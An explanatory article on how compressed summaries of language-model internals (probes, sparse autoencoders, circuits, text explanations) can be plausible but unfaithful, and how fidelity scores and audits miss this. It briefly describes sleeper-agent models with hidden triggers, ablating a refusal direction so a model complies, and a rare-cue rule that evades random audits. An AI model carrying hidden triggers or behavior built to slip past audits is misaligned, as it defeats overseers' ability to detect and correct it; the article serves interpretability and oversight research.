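# Plausible but wrong compressed summaries of AI model behavior, and how to detect them

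## How a large model is reduced to a short account

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, are set by training. Developers design the training but do not choose the parameters. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those mechanisms. Its findings mostly reach other people as compressed summaries, accounts of a model's behavior or internals that are much shorter than the model and leave something out. A compressed summary can be a single claim, such as "This model refuses harmful requests because of one internal quantity", a list of twenty labeled components, or a paragraph of English.

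People compress large models because nobody can read one in full. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a person reading one per second without a break would need about 89,000 years. Even that would not make the model "transparent" in the strict sense given in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which requires that a person can hold the entire model in mind at once and step through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. No large model comes close, and Lipton adds that a big enough decision tree fails too. Researchers therefore break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, a process that Sharkey and colleagues compare to taking apart an engine. The first two steps compress the model, so the accuracy of the result depends a good deal on the testing.

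### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each one. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

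$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$. The attention term adds information from other tokens, which gives $h'_\ell$. The last term is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate entries are the neurons. After the final layer, one more matrix turns the activation into a score for every possible next token.

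Real activations have thousands of entries, but a toy model with three can show how they work. The toy model only decides whether to refuse a request. It computes a refusal score by multiplying the first entry by 0.6, the second by 0.8 and the third by 0, then adding the results, and it refuses when the score exceeds 1. The activations (2, 1, 3) and (0, 2.5, 3) both score 2, although their first two entries are quite different. The decision depends only on how far an activation extends along the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is what the score measures. A fixed pattern like this is called a direction.

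A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) retells an old and famous example: in some early language models, the list of numbers for "queen" is roughly the list for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female direction. The hypothesis uses directions rather than single neurons because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a model stores more features than its activations have entries by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if only a few features are present at a time, a layer can hold exponentially more features than neurons and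 later layers can still access them easily. The proof distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the vector that recovers the feature from it, either of which could be called "the direction for cats".

The hypothesis is a working approximation. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two numbers to describe, and Lee and colleagues list several other exceptions. They also describe a case where the result depended on which property the researchers looked for. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to recover the board from its activations. Simple classifiers for black and white pieces were 62–75% accurate. When the researchers used "my piece" and "your piece" as the categories instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

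### Removing, copying in and adding

Researchers can measure an activation without changing the model, or they can intervene by changing an internal quantity to see how the output changes. Three kinds of intervention are common in this field.

Ablation removes a quantity, most crudely by overwriting it with zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the quantity's average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. One can also ablate a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. In the toy model, this changes (2, 1, 3) to (0.8, −0.6, 3), so the score drops to 0 and the model complies. Zeroing the third number instead leaves the score at 2.

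Ablation is imprecise because an activation carries many kinds of information at once. In the middle of "The Colosseum is in", an activation may encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating it damages all of these together. Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark it is. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so those cannot explain the shift. Using an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt as the source would test for language instead. Each patching result therefore concerns the difference between two particular prompts, and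 Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it does not extend to prompts outside the set tested.

Steering adds a direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activation while the model runs. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) with strength 2 to the harmless activation (1, −0.75, 0) gives (2.2, 0.85, 0), which scores 2, so the toy model refuses a request it would otherwise have answered. A common way to find a direction in a real model is to average the activations over prompts that produce a behavior and subtract the average over prompts that do not.

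### Five kinds of summary

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, which may use at most $k$ neurons, for more than 100 properties in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With $k = 1$, the summary is a single neuron and a threshold. A sparse probe keeps a few entries of the activation and their weights, and drops the rest, along with everything the model does afterward. It supports the claim that, on similar text, these $k$ neurons are enough to tell whether the property is present, with the measured accuracy. Even the name of the property depends on the data. Gurnee and colleagues note that if the examples are only names of people, some politicians and some not, the probe cannot tell a neuron for politicians from one that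 responds to anything political.

A single-feature story names one direction in a model's activations and attributes a behavior to it. The best-known example is about refusal. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on prompts that a model answers from the average on prompts it refuses, and found that intervening along the resulting direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. The story keeps one number per activation and leaves out other directions, other layers and any parallel route to the same behavior. The experiment supports only the claim that changing this direction at this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested, and Barez and colleagues stress that there may be undiscovered structures that also matter for refusal.

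Low-rank summaries are based on variation rather than on a named property. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then repeats this at right angles to the directions already found, and the researcher keeps the first few. To compare two models, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) keeps enough directions to explain 90% of the variance, then tests whether one model's coordinates can be predicted from the other's. A similar procedure works on weight matrices. Keeping only the top directions discards those with little variation, even if the output depends on them. A summary of activations made this way shows how many directions contain most of the variation on the inputs tested, but not what those directions mean or whether the model uses them.

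A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations closely while using few latents at a time. Suppose an SAE for the toy model has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) among its latents. It could approximate (2, 1, 3) as 2 times the first plus 3 times the second, which gives (1.2, 1.6, 3). The difference, (0.8, −0.6, 0), is the reconstruction error, and the summary leaves it out. The reader sees which latents are active, how strongly, and usually a short label for each, written by a person or another model after looking at text on which the latent is active. The SAE itself shows only that the activation is close to a sum of these latents, which may or may not match features of the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for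 Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that different sparse dictionaries can do about equally well on the training objective, so a good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary matches the model's own concepts.

Text explanations are the furthest removed from the underlying numbers. One method, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a new prompt that sets up a pattern of repetition (cat to cat, 135 to 135, hello to hello) and treats the model's continuation as a description of the activation. Another, LatentQA, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. These explanations keep only what the explaining model puts into words, and they can be very easy to read. But they show only that the explaining model wrote this text when given this activation. The text may not describe the activation, because the explaining model may infer the likely original prompt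 and guess a sensible explanation from that. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this shortcut to be severe and widespread.

### Predicting, representing and causing

People use all five kinds of summary to support three different claims. The predictive claim is that the summary lets you forecast the output. The representational claim is that the quantity in the summary stands for a certain property inside the model. The causal claim is that the quantity helps produce the output, so changing it would change what the model does. The predictive claim can be true when the other two are false, as the toy model shows. Suppose its third number is 3 when a request ends in a question mark and 0 otherwise, and a researcher tests four requests.

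| Request | Activation | Refusal score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a bomb? | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | refuses |
| Where can I buy stolen cards? | (0, 2.5, 3) | 2 | refuses |
| Translate this letter. | (1, −0.75, 0) | 0 | complies |
| Summarize this article. | (−2, 1.5, 0) | 0 | complies |

A sparse probe limited to one entry will pick the third, because the rule "refuses if the third number is above 1.5" gets all four requests right, while no threshold on the first or second number separates the refusals from the rest. But the third number records punctuation, not harmfulness. Setting it to 0 or 300 would leave every response the same, so it does not cause refusal either. The rule also makes the wrong prediction for "Give me instructions for a bomb." because that request ends with a full stop.

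This is less contrived than it looks. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) explains why. When a model's last step is multiplication by a matrix, the prediction depends only on the part of the activation that the matrix does not send to zero. A probe can still read the rest of the activation, which has no effect on the prediction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that, in a language model, probes fitted by ordinary least squares, the most standard kind of regression, pick out directions that are unfaithful under intervention. The claim that a model represents a property linearly also needs its own evidence, because an accurate probe is neither necessary nor sufficient to show this, according to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026).

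Interventions can help test the causal claim, within limits. Joshi and colleagues explain what each type of evidence can show about refusal. If a classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not establish that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold up against a new way of getting around refusals. Similarly, a steering direction that reliably makes a model more polite can be used to control politeness, but it may mix several concepts or act by a route that the model does not normally use.

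Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. Readers disagree, for example, about whether verbs like "encodes" make a causal claim or only describe.

Sometimes prediction is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC (a standard measure of ranking accuracy) above 99%, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. That result is very good for an alarm, but it doesn't show what to change in the model to remove the behavior.

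## Plausible, faithful and adequate explanations

The sleeper-agent probe is accurate enough to raise an alarm but doesn't help repair the model, so how good a compressed summary is depends partly on what it is used for. Its usefulness is separate from whether it is true of the model and from whether people believe it.

A summary is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful to the extent that it accurately describes how the model produces its behavior. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often conflate these two properties, and that doing so is dangerous. Faithfulness depends only on the summary and the model, whereas plausibility depends on the audience, since an explanation that satisfies a judge may not satisfy a statistician. Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot assess faithfulness by reading the explanation,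 because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. They also advise against scoring explanations by comparing them with human-written answers, which reflect what people think the model should do.

A summary is adequate if it is accurate enough for a stated use on a stated range of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for this idea, though they do not use the word. Any short account loses information, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for a standard that would let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. A method might meet that standard for one task but not another (for the sentiment of movie reviews but not for question answering, for example), or in only some regions of the input space. Once someone has stated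 the use and the inputs, a summary is either adequate or not, even though faithfulness is a matter of degree.

### How the three come apart

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation attributes the prediction to earlier convictions, but the model based it on the defendant's address. The judge has no reason to look further, and the defense will spend its time disputing the convictions. Jacovi and Goldberg say this may be the worst case, which seems right because a wrong explanation that also looks wrong at least prompts somebody to check it.

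Such explanations can arise without any intent to deceive. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model explains them. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its training rewarded it for sounding like a player, whether or not it accurately described the first model's decisions. Lipton sees a similar problem in human institutions, where officials have attributed admissions decisions to virtues like "leadership" that disguised racial or gender discrimination.

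A faithful explanation can look wrong. Lipton retells the case of a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. "Asthma lowers the risk" was true of the model, though it sounds like a mistake. Patients with asthma died less often in the data because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, the same patients would lose the treatment that had protected them. The hospital would need to know about this rule, but reviewers who kept only the explanations doctors found convincing would probably have rejected it.

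An unfaithful explanation can still be adequate for a narrow use. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that were important to a model's answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with better-looking explanations. The highlighting is adequate for deciding when to trust an answer, but useless for finding out which words the model used. A user study therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because even unfaithful explanations will help users if the more convincing ones tend to accompany correct answers.

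### Idealizations and a hard case

Some false statements are good science. Physics students learn that a block on a frictionless slope at angle $\theta$ accelerates at $g\sin\theta$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². At 30 degrees that gives 4.9 m/s². Real slopes have friction, and with a friction coefficient $\mu$ the acceleration is

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

On a slippery surface with $\mu = 0.05$ this comes to about 4.5 m/s², so the frictionless answer is roughly 9% too high. With $\mu = 0.6$ a resting block would not slide. The physicist knows that the assumption is false and can calculate when the error becomes too large. The simplification keeps the real cause of the motion, which is gravity pulling the block along the slope.

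The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends idealizations of this kind as parts of models that help people understand the world. Another philosopher, Nguyen, notes in *The seductions of clarity* that people choosing a model must still aim to get the world right overall. Will Fleisher extends the defense to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics object that explaining a complicated model with a simpler one is mere rationalization, because the simpler one works in a completely different way. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misrepresent their subjects but still provide genuine understanding.

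That reply shows that a false statement doesn't always disqualify a summary, but it doesn't excuse every false summary. For example, the account of refusal as a single direction can be a legitimate idealization if its author says that other parts of the model may contribute and reports how much refusal remains after ablating the direction. If the author presents the direction as the whole mechanism and other parts do contribute, the account is just wrong.

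A summary is harder to classify when it predicts every output correctly but misdescribes the mechanism. Suppose a model correctly adds any pair of two-digit numbers. According to the summary, it adds the units, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the tens. This procedure gives the model's answer every time, but the model has actually memorized all 8,100 sums and looks them up.

One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests of faithfulness is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, a summary that matched every output could not be wrong about the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merits of this assumption for later discussion. The addition model is a counterexample, because looking up an answer is a different process from carrying a one. A carrying procedure could extend to three-digit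 numbers, but the table has no entries for them. Erasing the stored answer to 36 + 59 would spoil only that sum, whereas breaking the carry from the units would spoil 3,645 sums.

The summary is therefore unfaithful. It is adequate for predicting the model's answers to two-digit sums, but not for predicting what the model will do with larger numbers or for repairing the model. It is also not an idealization, because carrying plays no part in how the model gets its answers.

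People can easily miss this kind of error because "How does this work?" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help. A compressed summary carries the opposite risk, that readers see it predicts what the model does and assume they have learned the mechanism.

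### Why wrong summaries convince

People tend to like explanations with few causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told university students about an alien with two symptoms and asked for the most satisfying explanation. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two other diseases that caused one symptom each. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. This could be sensible, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one.

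So in a second experiment Lombrozo gave 144 students the frequencies. In the most lopsided version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 67% of aliens have both common diseases and under 7% have the rare one, which makes the two-disease explanation ten times as likely. Even so, 39% of the students who saw this version preferred the single disease. Only 18 students saw it, but in a later experiment 41% of a new group of 27 also preferred the single disease.

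Most of the students (69%) correctly solved a problem that required the same type of calculation, so bad arithmetic is not the main reason. They also took account of the frequencies, since fewer chose the single disease as it became less likely, at about the rate that is correct under probability theory. But as a group they behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the alternative, so they needed unusually strong evidence to abandon it.

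The third experiment suggests that choosing the simple explanation can distort how people remember the evidence. Students watched a series of aliens being tested for each disease, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common each disease was. In one version, the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single-disease one. Students who chose two diseases estimated on average that 8% of aliens had the single disease, close to the true figure of about 7%. Those who chose the single disease estimated 19%. Lombrozo argues that the choice probably caused the overestimate, because students overestimated only when the simple explanation was quite unlikely.

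In a version where the two-disease explanation was one and a half times as likely, 61% of students chose the single disease. When Lombrozo also told students how many aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% did. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The drop to 17% suggests that compressed summaries should include the comparison, for example by reporting how well two or ten directions predict refusal alongside how well one does.

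The preference for simple explanations depends on the causal structure. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found the preference strongest in cases like Lombrozo's, where one or two causes explain two independent effects. It was modest when a single effect could be explained by one cause or by two acting jointly, and it reversed in a third arrangement. An account of refusal usually concerns a single effect, so Lombrozo's numbers may overstate the bias toward simple accounts of refusal. Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true is a separate question, and it affects how overseers should choose between accounts.

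People also overrate how well they understand the explanations they already have. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

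The illusion matters here because most compressed summaries are accounts of mechanisms. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have it too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that trust in the source can make a shallow explanation seem deep. Readers can turn the original experiment into a simple check by trying to write out the steps by which the named component produces the behavior before they rely on a summary. According to Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, even explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion, so a failed attempt may make readers more careful about other summaries.

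Nguyen suggests why people don't usually make such an attempt. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a quick signal that they have thought about something enough. Nguyen proposes that the feeling of clarity is one such signal. People keep investigating while they are confused and stop when the matter feels clear. But they can feel this clarity without understanding the matter, and an inaccurate system of ideas can produce it. A system feels clear if it makes things easy to categorize, connect and explain to others. A designer who does not care about truth has an advantage, because they can choose every part of the system to produce that feeling. The system doesn't have to survive a thorough investigation if it feels clear soon enough that people never carry one out.

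This can happen without malice. Nguyen's examples include grade averages and citation counts, which institutions adopt for good administrative reasons and people then use to judge education and scholarship in general. Labels and scores for parts of a neural network are convenient in the same way. A researcher can sort them, add them up and report them, and doing so feels like progress in understanding the model.

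Nguyen acknowledges that the argument rests on a supposition, a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that people are more likely to accept statements they can process easily, such as those in a more legible font. Either way, it is sensible to investigate harder when an idea seems to explain everything without effort.

### One neuron, several concepts

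*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes this problem in real neurons from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the sentences that give it the highest values and look for what they share. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for the same neurons on several datasets. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to share a different concept in each of three datasets. Someone who looked at only one dataset could have confidently labeled the neuron with that dataset's concept.

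Bolukbasi and colleagues report that other neurons in BERT can also seem to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex, and that directions combining several neurons can mislead in the same way. A pattern in the top sentences is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people would find one where there is nothing to find, such as in a random network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences. BERT tends to give similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie farthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. The dataset determines which sentences those are. For example, a neuron whose value rises both for sentences with dates and for sentences about music would look like a date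 neuron in a collection of history articles and a music neuron in a collection of concert reviews. Both labels are plausible, and each might be adequate for sorting sentences within its own collection, but neither is a faithful account of the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find evidence that some directions keep their meaning across datasets, so top examples can suggest a correct label, although one dataset is not enough to confirm it. The phrase "interpretability illusion" has since taken on another, more technical meaning in a dispute over methods for intervening on directions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that, under this meaning, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions.

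About six months before the BERT paper, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition and should demand falsifiable hypotheses. They show how to improve a hypothesis in stages. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function", is untestable because it's unclear what would count against it. The second, "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons", is testable but weak because, as the BERT results show, a neuron can look selective for one concept in one dataset and for a different concept in another. A better hypothesis predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy.

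The strongest predictions specify where ablation should cause damage and how much. If the network depends on single neurons that respond to curves, then ablating one should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective that neuron is for curves. If the network instead spreads the feature across many neurons, ablating a direction that combines them should do more damage than ablating any one neuron. The results can then support one account over the other.

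Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos report that Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated this neuron and found minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. The label had some basis, since the neuron carried information about sentiment, but the network could detect sentiment about as well without it. Leavitt and Morcos caution that ablation removes a neuron from a network that has already learned with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a neuron. To study that, they trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image, and found that this selectivity was largely unnecessary.

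They also advise researchers to be more skeptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to "question their 'wow'". Nguyen's advice about clarity is similar, but a skeptic who has a hypothesis has something specific to test. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends preregistration, which means committing to predictions before seeing the results. For neuron 221, a researcher could choose a label using the first dataset and write down the prediction that, in the second, new sentences that fit the label will give the neuron higher values than similar sentences that do not. The researcher could also predict which of the model's answers will change when the neuron is ablated, and how much more they will change than when a random direction is ablated.

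## Fidelity scores and what an average hides

Researchers usually measure how well a prediction holds with a fidelity score, a number for how closely a summary, or a model rebuilt from it, matches the original. A summary can do well on one such score and badly on another. Almost all fidelity scores are averages over a set of inputs, and many also depend on a reference point the researcher chose.

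### Comparing outputs and activations

The simplest score is the agreement rate. If $M(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ and $S(x)$ is the answer that the summary predicts, then over $n$ inputs

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[S(x_i)=M(x_i)]$$

where each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The target is whatever the model does, including its mistakes.

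Agreement ignores confidence. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 90% and "Paris" 10%, while the summary predicts 60% and 40%. They agree on the top answer, but the probabilities are quite different. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that difference by summing over every possible next token $y$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_y p_M(y)\,\ln\frac{p_M(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.23 here. It becomes large when the summary gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the model.

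For SAEs and low-rank summaries, the usual starting point is the activation itself. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always guessing the average gives 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, normalize their reconstruction errors this way.

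A low FVU doesn't mean the summary kept what matters for the output. In the toy refusal model with its four requests, one summary keeps the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the third entry, and drops everything else. Its FVU is 47%, and the model rebuilt from it makes all four decisions correctly. Another summary keeps the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the third entry, and drops the refusal direction. Its FVU is better, at 34%, but the rebuilt model never refuses. In real models the problem can be worse, because a single direction sometimes accounts for most of the variance.

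Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse it predicts text. The measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

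*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Because the losses are averages, texts where the SAE lowers the loss can cancel out texts where it raises it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) avoids this by taking the absolute difference in loss for each text before averaging.

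### Removing parts and swapping them

Other scores measure what happens when researchers remove the parts that a summary calls important. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two of these for explanations that highlight words in the input. If $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer on text $x$, and $r$ is the highlighted part, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

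Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence drops to 30% without the highlighted words, and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6 (higher is better), and sufficiency is the second, 0.05 (lower is better).

Both scores can be manipulated because they use texts with pieces missing, which a model rarely sees otherwise. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an add-on that detects such texts and changes the output only for them. On one dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2.

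The same idea applies to circuits. A circuit is a compressed summary that names a small set of a model's components and connections, and attributes a task to them. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. In a common version, used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026),

$$\text{circuit faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

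where $m$ now stands for average performance, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The best value is 1. Despite its name, this score covers only part of faithfulness as defined earlier. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that it measures how much performance the circuit can support, and that the intact model may depend on the circuit much less, since other components may compensate when it is gone.

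Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the most demanding of these scores. The summary has to be a small program $H$ with a named variable $V$, together with a claim about where the model stores $V$. The researcher patches the stored quantity from a source input $s$ into the model's run on a base input $b$, and makes the same swap in the program. IIA is the share of pairs for which the two outputs match, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines it:

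$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs. This test could expose the model that memorized its sums, because a lookup table has no carry to copy. If the model did carry ones, copying the carry from 28 + 35 into 12 + 34 should change its answer from 46 to 56. But the pairs have to be informative. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

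| Score | What it measures | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | How often the summary predicts the model's answer | Predictive |
| KL divergence | How far apart the output probabilities are | Predictive, and causal if one set comes from an intervention |
| FVU | How much variation in the activations is missing | None of the three by itself |
| Loss recovered | How much of the damage from deletion the reconstruction avoids | Predictive, and causal only for the reconstruction as a whole |
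| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | How the output changes when only the named parts remain, or only they are gone | Causal |
| IIA | How often a swap has the predicted effect | Causal and representational |

A high loss-recovered score doesn't support the labels on individual latents, because the test replaces the activation with a reconstruction from all the latents at once. *SAEBench* (2025) treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a necessary but not sufficient check on an SAE.

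### A rule that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a company uses a model to process expense claims. The model approves claims under 500 dollars and rejects larger ones, but does the opposite for the 1% of claims that carry a certain project code. The summary "It approves claims under 500 dollars" agrees with the model 99% of the time and is wrong about every claim with the code. KL divergence doesn't help if it is averaged too. If the model and the summary each assign 99% probability to their answer, the divergence is 0 on ordinary claims and 4.5 on claims with the code, for an average of 0.045.

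An auditor who checks $n$ random claims will meet a cue of frequency $q$ at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

An audit of 100 claims has a 63% chance of including one with the project code, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. If the code appeared on one claim in 10,000, an audit of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 claims.

An auditor whose sample includes the code may still not recognize it. A sample of 100 claims will usually contain it once or twice, if at all, and 99 matches out of 100 look like a good rule with a little noise. The code could also be more common in use than the 1% found in the audit, since an employee who learns about it can put it on every claim.

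Something similar happens with the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, also reproduce its mistakes. The circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15% of its errors. Three circuits found by automated methods matched 11% to 42% of the errors. The hand-found circuit still agrees with the model about 99% of the time overall, because the model is rarely wrong (225 times in one set of 26,000 prompts).

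One possible explanation for the gap is that the model's errors tend to be answers it chose by a small margin, which any small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers chosen by equally small margins. This shrank several of the gaps they had found on other tasks, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit. They also added 63 omitted components (attention heads at particular positions) to the hand-found circuit. On new prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.4 percentage points. The original circuit was evidently missing parts of the model that matter when the model makes errors, and its average score barely reflected this.

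### Subgroups, worst cases and searches

The simplest remedy is to report the score for each subgroup. For the expense model, the score would be 100% on cases without the code and 0% on cases with it. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) did this for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that approximate a model with a simple linear one. The approximation's accuracy differed between protected groups by 0.3% to 20.6%. For LIME, the gaps were larger when explanations used fewer features, so shortening a summary may reduce its accuracy more for some groups than for others.

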